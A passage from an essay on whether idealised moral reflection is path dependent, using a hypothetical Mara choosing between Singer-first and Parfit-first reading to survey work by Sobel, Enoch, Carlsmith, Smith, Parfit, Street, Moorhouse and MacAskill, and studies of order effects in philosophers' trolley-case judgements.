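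Another of the theses, by Beaulieu, responds to Rosati. Beaulieu thinks a good enough memory could do justice to several viewpoints, and that we should welcome a change of desire that comes from additional information. That may be true of any single change, but Mara might change in one way if the camp comes before the college and in another if the college comes first. Both changes would come from additional information, so she would still have no way to choose between them.

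Stephen Campbell's informed judge compares lives two at a time and uses a points system to break ties and remove circular rankings. Campbell hopes that such judges would converge. He asks only that the ranking be accurate, not perfectly precise, and notes that people can't rank ice cream flavours perfectly either. Judging each pair in both orders might reduce the influence of order, but the procedure would still need a rule for combining the results when the two orders gave opposite answers.

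Gwern's own reply drops the assumption that the ideal judge never errs. Any method of deciding what to do will fail on some sufficiently nasty case, so if the possibility of error ruled out ideal judges, it would rule out every other method too. This reply helps a realist, who can defer to a fallible judge, but not a full-information theorist, who has no standard apart from the judge's verdict.

A reader of Gwern's summary made a suggestion that I find no answer to in the critics' arguments.

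If some fully informed versions of Mara recommend the camp and others recommend the college, we can call the two lives incomparable. A good definition can leave some cases undecided, as a good definition of baldness does. But we then have to give up on a complete ranking and accept that the route can determine what an informed person prefers.

Defenders can also require less information. Murphy notes that the objections target theories that require full information, and that a theory with a more modest condition might avoid them. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams asked only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately. But if Mara can meet a lower standard without reading Parfit, then what is good for her may depend on whether she happened to read him.

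### Why improve desires that create value?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch challenged the whole project by asking why anyone who thinks that desires create value should want to improve the desires first. In his example, we charge a watch's battery because there is an independent fact about the time, which a watch with a flat battery will get wrong. If the watch's reading made it noon, we would have no such reason. Similarly, if Mara's desires make things valuable for her, it is unclear what correcting them would achieve.

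One answer Enoch considers is that idealised desires fit our convictions about what is good for people much better than actual desires do. He thinks a theory needs more support than that, since one could devise many theories that fit. People also trust their desires more when they know their options well, which Enoch explains by saying that they implicitly believe in independent facts about value and think knowledge helps them track those facts. He concedes that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise ordinary thinking about value is in a better position.

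Sobel replies that subjectivists have always had a good reason to appeal to informed desires. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for the option as it really is. Information lets the person respond to the actual option, and her response still determines its value. He compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, in case toothpaste has spoiled the first taste, but they have no prior view about which flavour ought to win.

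Enoch also holds that subjectivists already have a reason to favour actual desires, because only these connect a person's good to the person as she is. Sobel answers that people are alienated from some of their actual desires, and that hardly anyone feels alienated from butter pecan ice cream just because they had to try it to find out they liked it. Enoch rejects this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

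Sobel's reply seems right about ice cream, and it gives the subjectivist a reason to correct false beliefs. It helps less with the order of moral arguments. Toothpaste distorts the flavour because there is a fact about how the ice cream tastes to this person without it. When Mara reads Parfit after Singer, she may think that Singer has distorted her judgment or that he has taught her what to look for. To decide which, she would need a view about how she ought to respond to Parfit, which the procedure was supposed to provide.

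Sobel also accepts that his reason for idealising is only as strong as the prospect of a perfect forecast. In 1994 he argued that nobody could have such a forecast of every life open to her. In the later article he says he has not resolved that worry, though he still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being.

### No stored values to hold fixed

Even a perfect forecast would leave Mara with conflicts between the things she wants. Joe Carlsmith focuses on such conflicts in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" into a slot for its utility function, the rule it uses to rank outcomes. An engineer could make Clippy far smarter and better informed, then check the slot to confirm that its values hadn't changed.

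Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealisation is supposed to turn them into something that could play the role of Clippy's utility function. So an idealising subjectivist, who defines Mara's values by where the procedure ends, can't simply require the procedure to leave those values unchanged.

He thinks some of the view's appeal comes from an easier task, correcting mistakes about means. Of his eight examples of mistakes that idealisation should correct, only one is straightforwardly of this kind: Alfred takes his puppy to the park to make it happy, unaware that it is an unfeeling robot. Harriet, by contrast, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Full information isn't enough to work out which of her two desires should give way.

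Full information may also produce someone very strange. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world full of tiny mirror-like machines and patterns of light, which compute something that no human concept captures. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and warns that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. But he would also agree with the results of a sufficiently thorough brainwashing, so his agreement can't show that he ought to trust the process.

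### Who chooses the procedure?

To separate good procedures from brainwashing, Carlsmith considers whether some procedure is privileged regardless of what the person thinks of it. His best candidate is full information. If there are no independent truths about value, someone who knows all the facts has nothing left to discover, and what she values is then up to her. He is sympathetic to this view but doubts that it gives the informed self much authority. For example, nobody deciding whether to put down a dog would think the question settled by what the dog would want if it had a galaxy-sized brain.

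Carlsmith points out that even a person who eventually learns every fact, reads every novel and has every experience might arrive at very different values if the order were reversed. The route certainly matters in ordinary lives. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, so you move to Delaware with her and read Seneca. Skipping the process and imagining the informed person directly doesn't remove the dependence on route, because the same person could have become many different, equally informed people.

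If we add detail to the procedure until it allows only one route, for example with a rule that puts Singer before Parfit, then we are choosing the route when we choose the procedure. Even the weight that a procedure gives to simplicity needs a justification. Carlsmith considers borrowing the standards that work in science. Simplicity may deserve weight in science because the truth is often simple, but that reason does not apply where there is no independent truth to find. The familiar advice to reflect in a cool hour also needs a justification, and it is hard to give one without some prior view about values.

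Mara could instead use whatever procedure she now trusts. Sobel describes a somewhat similar later proposal by Rosati, based on the desires a person would have under conditions that she herself finds authoritative when sober and aware. But Mara may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about what to value. On some days she trusts long solitary reading, and on others arguments with friends. To use Carlsmith's comparison, telling her to resolve this by the best procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule.

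Mara's answer may also depend on the weather, what she had for breakfast, or the order in which she has read certain books. In that case the route has already influenced the outcome before idealised reflection begins, because it shaped her ideas about how to reflect. And if her present preference for a procedure settles how she should reflect, that preference becomes the one attitude she can't be wrong about. This is odd, because people revise such preferences. If Mara learned that her favourite method would make her give up a conviction she treasures, she might reasonably start to doubt the method. Other people might choose procedures that fixed their beliefs early and kept them permanently ignorant, and we would want to tell them that they would choose differently if they thought about it more.

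One could then say that the right procedure is the one Mara would choose after idealisation. As it stands, this is circular, because she needs a procedure to become the person who chooses. We can avoid the circularity by requiring only that a procedure be self-ratifying, meaning that the person who comes out of it endorses it. In the earlier notation, procedure *p* and route *r* pass the test if someone with the values *E*(*s*, *p*, *r*) would choose *p* and *r*.

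Carlsmith's example of a novel shows how little this test rules out. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic, but it regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose Mara, an altruist, learns that it would do the same to her. If she reads it, she will think it showed her a better way to live and be glad she read it. If she avoids it, she will remain an altruist and be glad she escaped. Both routes pass the test, though they lead to opposite values.

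A machine that produces bliss raises the same difficulty. People who spend time in it come to regard the bliss as the highest good because it rewards the brain so strongly, though travel and romantic love reward the brain in much the same way. Someone who has used the machine says she has discovered how good pleasure can be, while someone who hasn't says the user is addicted, and each approves of her own history.

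The reason is that if a process leaves someone devoted to a goal, she will usually be glad it did, even if she was brainwashed into maximising paperclips. Some processes would fail the test. For example, someone tricked into valuing honesty might condemn the trick. But both the reader and the avoider of the novel pass, so Mara can't use the test to decide whether to open the book.

One possible rule excludes persuasion that would have worked whatever its content, as when an orator can convince an audience of anything. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but he notes that people would also have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there. The rule also wouldn't exclude the novel, because the novel persuades through its content.

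Mara could have other versions of herself check each step. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, and finds no reason to stop at ten copies rather than a hundred, or at a thousand years rather than a billion. He allows that the answers might stop changing at some point, or that one might learn to tolerate some vagueness. A commenter on the essay proposed a less ambitious process, a series of small improvements in which the person at each stage approves the next, and Carlsmith agreed that it was reasonable to defer to. It would protect Mara from having her values suddenly changed by a novel or a machine. But she could approve every small step on the route that begins with Singer, and also every small step on the one that begins with Parfit. Unless both routes eventually lead to the same values, anyone who wants a single answer to what she would value on reflection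 has to specify which book she reads first.

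## What are the reasons to expect convergence, and to expect divergence?

Nobody has observed a person reflecting for a thousand years, so the cases for convergence and divergence rest mostly on argument. Most of the philosophical arguments concern whether different people would come to agree if they all reflected well, which in the earlier notation is whether *E*(*s*, *p*, *r*) stays the same when *s* changes. Mara's question is whether two routes from the same start lead to the same values. If everyone would reach the same values from any start and by any route, Mara's two routes must lead to the same values too. A good argument for that kind of agreement would therefore settle her case. An argument that people would disagree settles less, because Mara and Ben could disagree permanently even if neither one's route made any difference.

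### Smith on fully rational agents

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith held that nobody has a reason that would justify doing anything unless all fully rational agents would converge in their desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. *Do the desires of rational agents converge* (Sobel 1999) sets out what Smith meant by full rationality. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. She pictures her options well, finds the right means to her ends, isn't depressed or apathetic, and cares whether her desires fit together and can be justified. This account doesn't require her to want any particular thing, so it would be a real discovery if all such people wanted the same things.

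Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, recalls why he wanted convergence. Two people can each have general, coherent and unified desires and still want very different things. If those desires determined what was desirable, morality would vary from person to person. Smith wanted morality to be objective without adding anything to the natural world, and requiring ideal people to agree seemed to achieve both, because a desire that only one person had would then justify nothing. He was optimistic that they would agree, largely because of the record of moral argument, which he thought tends to bring people together, as it did over slavery.

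Smith treated a person's tastes as part of her circumstances, so he did not expect ideal reasoners to share them. Everyone, including a beer drinker, can agree that if she preferred wine, she would have a reason to go to a good wine bar nearby. Sobel thinks this deals well with tastes, but not with what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For Smith to be right, ideal reasoners would have to agree on which of their preferences are ideals rather than tastes, and then agree on the ideals. These include personal ideals that nobody thinks binding on others, such as one person's wish to dress fashionably even if she stops caring about fashion.

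Mara's priorities are ideals. The Mara who began with Singer wants to go on helping people in trouble even if she loses interest in them, and the Mara who began with Parfit feels the same about future generations. Each is happy to let the other follow her own tastes in things like ice cream, but neither accepts that a change of heart would make it right to abandon her cause.

Whether ideal reasoners would converge also depends on how specifically we describe what they want. Sobel contrasts two people who both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud with two people who both want to hear music. It would be astonishing if all ideal reasoners agreed as closely as the Rolling Stones fans. They may well all want to live a good life, but we can infer almost nothing from that about what they would do. Defenders of convergence will always find some agreement if they can choose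 the level of description after seeing what people want.

Smith's view requires every ideal reasoner to agree, and *The Moral Problem* considers Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal as a possible exception. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's answer to Harman is inadequate and that requiring unanimity is dangerously strong, since there would be no moral facts at all if one such criminal could be fully rational and still want to carry on. Sobel raises a similar worry about someone who follows Smith's procedure perfectly and then learns that other people who followed it arrived at different desires. On Smith's view, she has no reason to act on her desires, or to do anything else. Sobel sees nothing confused in the ordinary thought that her projects give reasons to her and not to others.

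Smith argued that without convergence, people who debate what there is reason to do would be talking past each other, since each would mean "reason for me". Sobel replies that they can debate one person's reasons. Whether Mara has a reason to work in the refugee camp depends on what she would want if she deliberated properly, and there is a fact about that, just as there is about the effects of red wine on the body. This is a good reply to Smith, and it works even if Mara and Ben would not agree, but it assumes that proper deliberation would lead Mara to the same answer by every route. If one route would lead her to the camp and another to the college, people debating her reasons would have no such fact to debate unless they also specified a route.

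Smith now thinks that his 1994 argument leads to a "dead end". He still believes that morality is objective, but he tries to derive it from what it is to be an agent, a creature that can find out about the world and satisfy its desires. He thinks that all reflective agents are subject to deontological requirements, which means roughly that some ways of treating others are wrong even when they would produce better results. If he is right, these requirements apply to Mara on every route, whatever she comes to want.

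### Parfit on agreement in ideal conditions

Parfit defended a more modest claim in *On What Matters* (2011). He believed that nearly all people would hold sufficiently similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood and thought carefully about the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. "Nearly all" and "sufficiently similar" make this easier to defend than Smith's claim of unanimity, which also concerns desires rather than beliefs. Parfit was a realist, so he did not think that agreement would make anything true. He thought that people can recognise truths about what matters, and that it would be hard to keep believing this if equally well-placed people disagreed about what those truths are.

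Much of Parfit's case for convergence is an explanation of why people disagree now. He argued that people disagree about ethics because they have different factual or religious beliefs, because one answer would be worse for them than another, or because they expect a precise answer to a question that has only a vague one. In ideal conditions, these sources of disagreement would disappear, or at least cause much less of it. Parfit also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories, descended from Kant, from the idea of a social contract and from consequentialism, largely coincide. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

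The image fits Mara, who also approaches one subject from two sides. If she meets Parfit's conditions on both routes but ends up with different beliefs, that counts against his view as much as a disagreement between two people would. He could reply that the order in which she read the books was a distorting influence. But he would then need evidence of distortion besides the different outcomes, for the same reason that the convergence hypothesis needs a list of obvious mistakes drawn up in advance.

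*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* distinguishes convergence that occurs for rational reasons from convergence that does not, and only the rational kind would support realism. If all of Mara's routes led to the same values because she met the same persuasive teacher on each one, the convergence hypothesis would be true of her, but this would not support Parfit's view.

### Street's coherent eccentrics

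The philosopher Sharon Street objects that a person could be perfectly coherent and well informed and still have values that almost everyone finds bizarre. She calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics. One, invented by Parfit himself, is a man who cares about his future pain as other people do, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day and that he will hate it when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this man plainly irrational. Street argues that if we imagine him in enough detail, and imagine him consistent, we find a very strange set of values but no mistake of fact or logic. Another, from Gibbard, is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and pursues this aim without confusion.

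Smith's claim covers every possible rational agent, so a single rational agent with eccentric desires would refute it. He can partly answer this objection, because he also requires rational desires to be suitably general, and a desire that makes an exception for Tuesdays doesn't seem general enough. But this requirement doesn't rule out Caligula, whose desire for suffering is as general as the desire to relieve it.

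The eccentrics are a weaker objection to Parfit's claim if it is a prediction about human beings, since nobody has met a person who doesn't care what happens to them on future Tuesdays. But they suggest another explanation for the agreement he predicts, which is that humans share a psychology that Caligula lacks. If humans would agree in ideal conditions only for that reason, their agreement is no evidence that they have recognized a truth.

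Street argues that coherence and information can't make Caligula kind, so there is no guarantee that they will lead Mara to the same values by both routes. But Street's cases show at most that the starting point matters, and both of Mara's routes start from her own decent and fairly ordinary values. Those values may limit where she can end up, which could make the two routes converge.

### The convergent morality thesis

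A post on the Effective Altruism Forum defends the convergent morality thesis, a version of convergence that an anti-realist can accept. The thesis is that a non-negligible fraction of all possible minds, including ours, would want approximately the same things after idealised reflection. The sequel, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, describes such a region of minds as a basin, because minds that start anywhere in it would reach roughly the same morality, just as rain that falls anywhere in a river's basin reaches the same river.

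The writer is about 75 per cent confident of the thesis, up from 60 per cent in a draft two years earlier, and warns that the figure isn't robust. The thesis allows for Street's eccentrics, who may start outside the basin. It also allows some path dependence, because an early step could carry someone who starts near the basin's edge out of it.

The evidence comes from three features of human reflection:

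- People can predictably make moral progress by reflecting, and they end up with answers and arguments that would have persuaded their former selves.
- The writer expects to move towards the views of clever people who have thought long about a topic more than they would move the other way, especially if they already know all the considerations the writer knows.
- If the writer had to hand someone the keys to the universe, it would matter more whether that person would work hard to find out what is right than what that person believes now.

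The writer finds all three more convincing for ethics than for aesthetics, but less secure than their counterparts in mathematics. They are also weaker for people from distant cultures, about whom the writer's evidence comes mainly from reading past philosophers.

A commenter replied that these observations show only that humans share some moral assumptions and methods, which may not be enough for convergence. The commenter added that conformity could explain the overlap. If people agree because they influence one another, we should expect no agreement with societies we have never met.

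The point about former selves is closest to Mara's case because it concerns a single person, but it supports convergence less than it seems to. Mara could probably win over her younger self, who had read nothing, to one view after years with Singer's ideas and to a different view after years with Parfit's. Either success would show progress only relative to where she started. To learn whether the two routes converge, one would have to know whether the two older Maras could persuade each other.

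Moral feelings may have evolved largely because they helped groups to raise more children, but on reflection people now seem to care about more than that. If this is right, the writer also gives a 40 per cent chance that each human would end up with significantly different values, with today's convergence a local effect that disappears before the end of reflection. The writer gives a 15 per cent chance that many humans would agree because of quirks of humanity that other kinds of mind don't share, and a 45 per cent chance that human reflection leads to something more universal, which some alien minds would reach as well. Agreement among humans alone gets the lowest probability because it requires human minds to be unusually similar to one another, whereas in the other two cases the same pattern holds for all minds.

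These figures don't add up to the 75 per cent because the thesis also counts minds that arrive at a shared aim through some grand bargain. Another commenter objected that people strike bargains because they haven't converged. A bargain would hardly help Mara, since only one of her possible older selves will ever exist. If she is among the humans who would agree with each other, whether for human or for universal reasons, her routes should meet too. The writer gives those two possibilities a combined 60 per cent. If humans would not agree, her routes might or might not meet. All of these numbers are one person's judgement and are not based on data.

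### Agreement from correcting mistakes

Other defenders of convergence expect it to come mainly from removing errors. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects agreement between the idealised selves of a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. The commenter argues that Catholicism is false and that a person has to avoid certain true thoughts to keep believing it. The commenter also expects a lot of convergence on whether slavery is wrong and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, but thinks differences over ice cream matter little because each person can have what she likes. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, a participant reports that a group of researchers regularly talk about a "path-independent attractor-well" for the future, which people would reach whoever was in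 charge.

A Catholic would disagree about which of the two is mistaken, but the form of the argument is sound. When a moral view rests on a factual claim, people who come to agree about the fact may then agree about the morality. The disagreement between Mara's two older selves seems to have neither of the convenient features. Neither self has to avoid a true thought to keep her view about possible people, and they can't each have what they like because Mara has only one income and one career.

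### Why present agreement may not last

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill make the fullest recent case for divergence in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future. They think it unlikely that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be moved to act on it. MacAskill writes that he has been surprised by how many people expect something like this, including some who are quite anti-realist.

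Moorhouse and MacAskill first explain why people agree as much as they do now. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal, so people with very different goals all want more of them. Hedonists think a life goes well if it feels good, and preference theorists think it goes well if the person gets what she wants, but both want to cure malaria. As technology improves and the easy gains run out, hedonists may aim for unbroken bliss in which a person has hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Preference theorists would consider that a poor life. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine each view as a list of improvements in order of priority. The lists match near the top but at some point have no more items in common, perhaps very far from the present world.

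The forum post contains a starker example, in which one society values only paperclips and another only staples. Both may work out rules against theft, since theft would slow production, but they would still fill the world with different things.

People also have reasons to conform. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a divine revelation that its members should give up polygamy, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill take such cases to show that outward conformity can turn into sincere belief. They are wary of surveys that appear to show values around the world becoming more liberal, partly because a different history might have spread different values. If conformity produces much of today's agreement, idealised reflection may undo that agreement, since a person who thinks alone in safety for a thousand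 years has little need to fit in.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's most general argument is that people have hardly begun to reflect. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, whichever way they went, so their closeness at that point is no evidence of how close they will be after 100 miles. If their headings differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of views, in which people who start close together tend to drift apart.

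A small calculation shows what this picture assumes. Suppose two copies of Mara start at the same point on a line, and each takes steps of one unit, left or right at random. After *n* steps, the typical distance between them (the root mean square) is √(2*n*), which is 3.2 units after 5 steps and 141 after 10,000. Suppose there is also a pull that moves each copy a tenth of the way back to a fixed point before each step. If that point is, for simplicity, where she started, the typical distance is 2.6 units after 5 steps and never rises much above 3.2.

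It would be very hard to tell after 5 steps whether there was a pull, but obvious after 10,000. So Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that closeness after a little reflection is poor evidence of closeness after a lot. But the random walk doesn't show that people will drift apart, because it leaves out the pull that believers in convergence expect. Whether people converge depends on how strongly good arguments, shared human feelings or moral truths pull on them as they reflect.

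### Two classical utilitarians

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that anything would make moral views converge if anti-realism is true, because ethics has so many free parameters. These are questions that a moral view leaves open and that must be settled before it can be used to judge which future is best. They suppose that two people have both become classical utilitarians, and so agree far more than most philosophers ever will. Both want the greatest total of pleasure over pain, no matter who has it.

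The two utilitarians must still agree about what pleasure is, which brains or other physical structures produce the most of it from given resources (a partly factual question), and which experiences are best. An advanced civilisation might produce a vast range of experiences, including many that no human has had or could have while remaining the same person. Suppose one utilitarian thinks a kind of serene absorption is, per unit of resources, a thousand times as valuable as a typical pleasant experience, while the other thinks this of a kind of rapture and considers serene absorption typical. If the first view prevails and the world fills with serene absorption, the second utilitarian will think the result a thousandth as good as it could have been. The first would think the same of a world full of rapture. They disagree this much even though they accept the same theory and may both have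 every fact right.

The experiences themselves may not settle the matter. A footnote in *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes the essay, quotes Parfit's observation that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, hearing music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If he is right, "more pleasure" has no obvious meaning when the pleasures differ in kind.

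One could reply that pleasure attracts and pain repels whoever feels them, so even anti-realists could converge on whatever attracts people most. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that an experience's attraction can differ from its value. People prize hard exercise and sad films, and an addict may crave a drug without thinking the experience worth having. Researchers have made mice strongly desire painful stimuli. These examples show that craving is a poor measure of value, but they don't exclude a better one, such as which of two experiences people would choose after trying both. That measure would bring back the problem of path dependence, because people would have to try the experiences in some order.

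A realist could say that one of the utilitarians is wrong about which experience is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that people are more likely to share beliefs if realism is true. But they expect the true morality to seem alien, so people might avoid learning it, or learn it without being motivated by it. Mara's two older selves could then agree about what is best and still care about different things. Since an endpoint consists of values, that would be a form of path dependence even if realism is true.

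*Science-informed normativity* (2022) presents a spectrum of what might happen when people restate their values in terms of a better understanding of the world. At one end, which the post labels moral anti-realism, very similar values come out very different. At the other, which it labels moral realism, very different values turn out to concern the same thing. But defining realism by convergence can mislead, because people could converge without any moral truth if their brains are alike, and they could miss a moral truth that exists.

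### From two people to one person

The two utilitarians are different people with different intuitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that choosing a procedure involves further choices, such as how much weight to give intuitions relative to simplicity, and how far a person is willing to move from her original views. These arguments concern differences in starting values and procedures, but both are the same on Mara's two routes, so it isn't obvious how much of the case for divergence applies to her.

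The random walk applies best here because Mara's two routes start from the same spot, whereas real people don't. The pull in the calculation can also take different forms. If it draws everyone's views towards one common point, perhaps because the arguments for it are better, Mara and Ben end up close together whichever routes they take. If it draws each person's views back towards her own deepest concerns, Mara stays near one place and Ben near another, again whichever routes they take. Anyone who watched only the two of them would see lasting disagreement and might wrongly conclude that the route matters.

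The argument from instrumental goods is a reason to distrust some evidence of convergence, but not by itself a reason to expect divergence. If both older Maras give to malaria charities, they may be doing so for reasons that will later lead them to diverge.

Free parameters can make Mara's values path dependent only where she has no settled answer herself. If she has always found excitement exhausting and calm delightful, she may favour serenity on every route, while Ben, who is easily bored, may favour rapture on every route. The parameter divides them without making either path dependent. But nobody has a settled attitude to an experience that no human has ever had. If nothing in Mara's starting values bears on the choice between two such experiences, the choice must depend on chance or on something she meets on the way, such as which one she samples first or which adviser describes them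 to her. The same holds for questions about possible people if she has never had any feelings about them.

So we should expect more agreement between one person's routes than between different people, but less agreement between those routes on questions far from anything the person cared about at the start. Freivogel's simulations fit the first expectation, since the starting point mattered much more than how ties were broken. They can't test the second, because the model doesn't distinguish sentences by how far they are from ordinary experience.

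Moorhouse and MacAskill describe possible changes that would weaken the hold of a person's starting values. They expect that people with advanced technology could enhance their bodies, or copy their minds into computers and then redesign them, and could rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. If Mara made such a choice early on one route and not on another, the two possible Maras could end up with less in common than Mara and Ben have now. The same technology could also reveal path dependence. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that each person might run billions of simulated processes of reflection, from different starting points and with different methods. Mara could keep her starting point and method fixed, change only the route, and see how much the results differ.

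### How much agreement is enough

Nearly everyone in these debates expects some convergence. Both older Maras think torture for fun is wrong, and so would almost anyone who reflected on it. This sort of agreement is easy to reach, because many different values lead to it. Agreement about the best possible future is much harder, because any remaining difference can prevent it. Suppose the best future depends on 20 questions, and two people have an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each. They would agree on all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time.

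Moorhouse and MacAskill need the demanding kind of convergence because they assume, from earlier in their series, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value that a future could have. They compare three possibilities: that almost no beings with different preferences would converge, that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems, and that a large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would all converge. Like the writer of the forum post, they find convergence among humans alone the least plausible. They think that shared human preferences are far too imprecise to single out such a narrow range of futures. In their view, only something in the world itself, such as better arguments for the true view, could lead people to it, and that would probably work on aliens too.

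The argument depends on its assumption that the target is narrow. If many futures are nearly as good as the best one, shared human preferences may be precise enough to reach one of them. In Mara's case, too, the precision needed depends on the choice. Her values at both endpoints support keeping a promise to a friend and giving something to charity. They differ on whether she should spend her career on present poverty or the long-run future, and that difference is important enough to count against the convergence hypothesis. They would almost certainly differ on how to design a perfect civilisation, but Mara will never have to design one. A person can therefore reasonably believe that her reflection converges for the choices she faces but not for the largest ones philosophers can describe.

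Several replies to Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay try to reduce the amount of agreement that people need. Some commenters said that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want, at least if those people are now similar to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is a reason to expect convergence even if anti-realism is true, but they doubt that people would keep this preference, because each person's reflective self will probably be extraordinarily different from her present self. They compare the commenters' hope to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. Even if people did keep the preference, it would make them more tolerant of different values but would not make their values the same.

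In a later *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse listed some views on which a person can be hopeful without expecting everyone to share her present values. She may want whatever is truly valuable and trust that the processes that shape the future will lead to it. She may expect those processes to resemble her own idealised reflection closely enough. Or she may care mostly about her own corner of the world, and be content if it goes well and nothing abhorrent happens elsewhere. Moorhouse thinks these views are less secure than they look but "not totally doomed". The first two still need some convergence, because if a process might lead to any of several values, she has little reason to trust the one it reaches.

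A participant in the same thread accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but questioned whether anyone should aim for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to an expedition looking for a small island. The participant preferred to compare society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and suggested improving the ship so that it reliably moves into better ones. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humanity will reach the best futures, a very good future may be the more sensible aim.

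For that purpose people only have to agree about which nearby changes are improvements, and they agree about that far more than about the ideal. But a ship that always moves to better water nearby can end up in different places, depending on which way it first turned. The participant accepts this and is content with a very good region that isn't the best. Mara could take the same attitude to her own reflection and ask only that each step improve on the last by the standards she has at the time. She would then not need the convergence hypothesis, but she would have to give up the idea that she was heading for one set of values all along.

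## Does the order of moral cases and arguments change what people conclude?

Researchers have tested the effect of order by giving randomly divided groups the same moral cases in different orders. Most of the cases take less than a minute to read. Researchers most often use the two trolley cases from Freivogel's example, here with a boxcar as the vehicle. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In Push, someone pushes a heavy man into its path to stop it. Most people think pushing the man is much worse.

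Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs like this to about 280 philosophers with at least a master's degree in the subject, as well as to other academics and people without an advanced degree. The order of the cases changed the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts. Schwitzgebel describes the pattern in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012). People who see Push first tend to condemn it, and then judge flipping the switch to be about as bad. People who see Switch first tend to accept flipping the switch, but not pushing the man. So the order affects whether people see a moral difference between the two cases, even after they have read both.

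### Expertise and a minute's reflection

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether expertise or reflection helps people resist order effects. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, who rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. The average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations that moved it from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for pushing the man changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, or 0.18 standard deviations. The share of people who gave the two acts the same rating was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when Push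 came first.

So the effect of order depends on the cases themselves, unlike in the toy model of entrenchment, where the first argument determined the outcome. People hold a firm view about pushing and a loose one about the switch, and they shift the loose view towards the firm one much more than the reverse. That fits the earlier suggestion that a person's routes should diverge most on questions where she has no settled answer.

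Half of the participants were told to reflect on each case. They had to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the story, and they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49. They were also less likely to give the two acts the same rating (39 per cent did, compared with 54 per cent of the others). But which case came first affected their answers just as much as it affected the others'.

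Philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, who called themselves experts on it, or who said they already had a stable opinion about it also showed order effects as large as everyone else's. Among ethics specialists, 26 per cent rated the acts the same when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. This gap was wider than among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be chance. The study was large enough to detect even a small advantage for philosophers as a whole, but it could easily have missed one for the specialists.

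The same people also chose between responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. When the options described deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when equivalent options described lives saved. Participants then faced a similar disaster in the opposite wording, and their answers moved towards those typical of the wording they had seen first. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reports that later studies have confirmed order effects in philosophers.

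The convergence hypothesis sets aside obvious mistakes, and a defender could count order effects among them, but it isn't clear that they belong there. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Sam Rickless suggests that people who see Switch first may notice that the act diverts an existing threat, while people who see Push first may notice that both acts are things one does to somebody. Both observations are accurate. On this account, people learn from the first case what to look for, much as Mara may think she learned from Singer how to read Parfit. Still, somebody who had both features in mind could weigh them together whichever case came first, and the participants evidently did not.

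### From cases to principles

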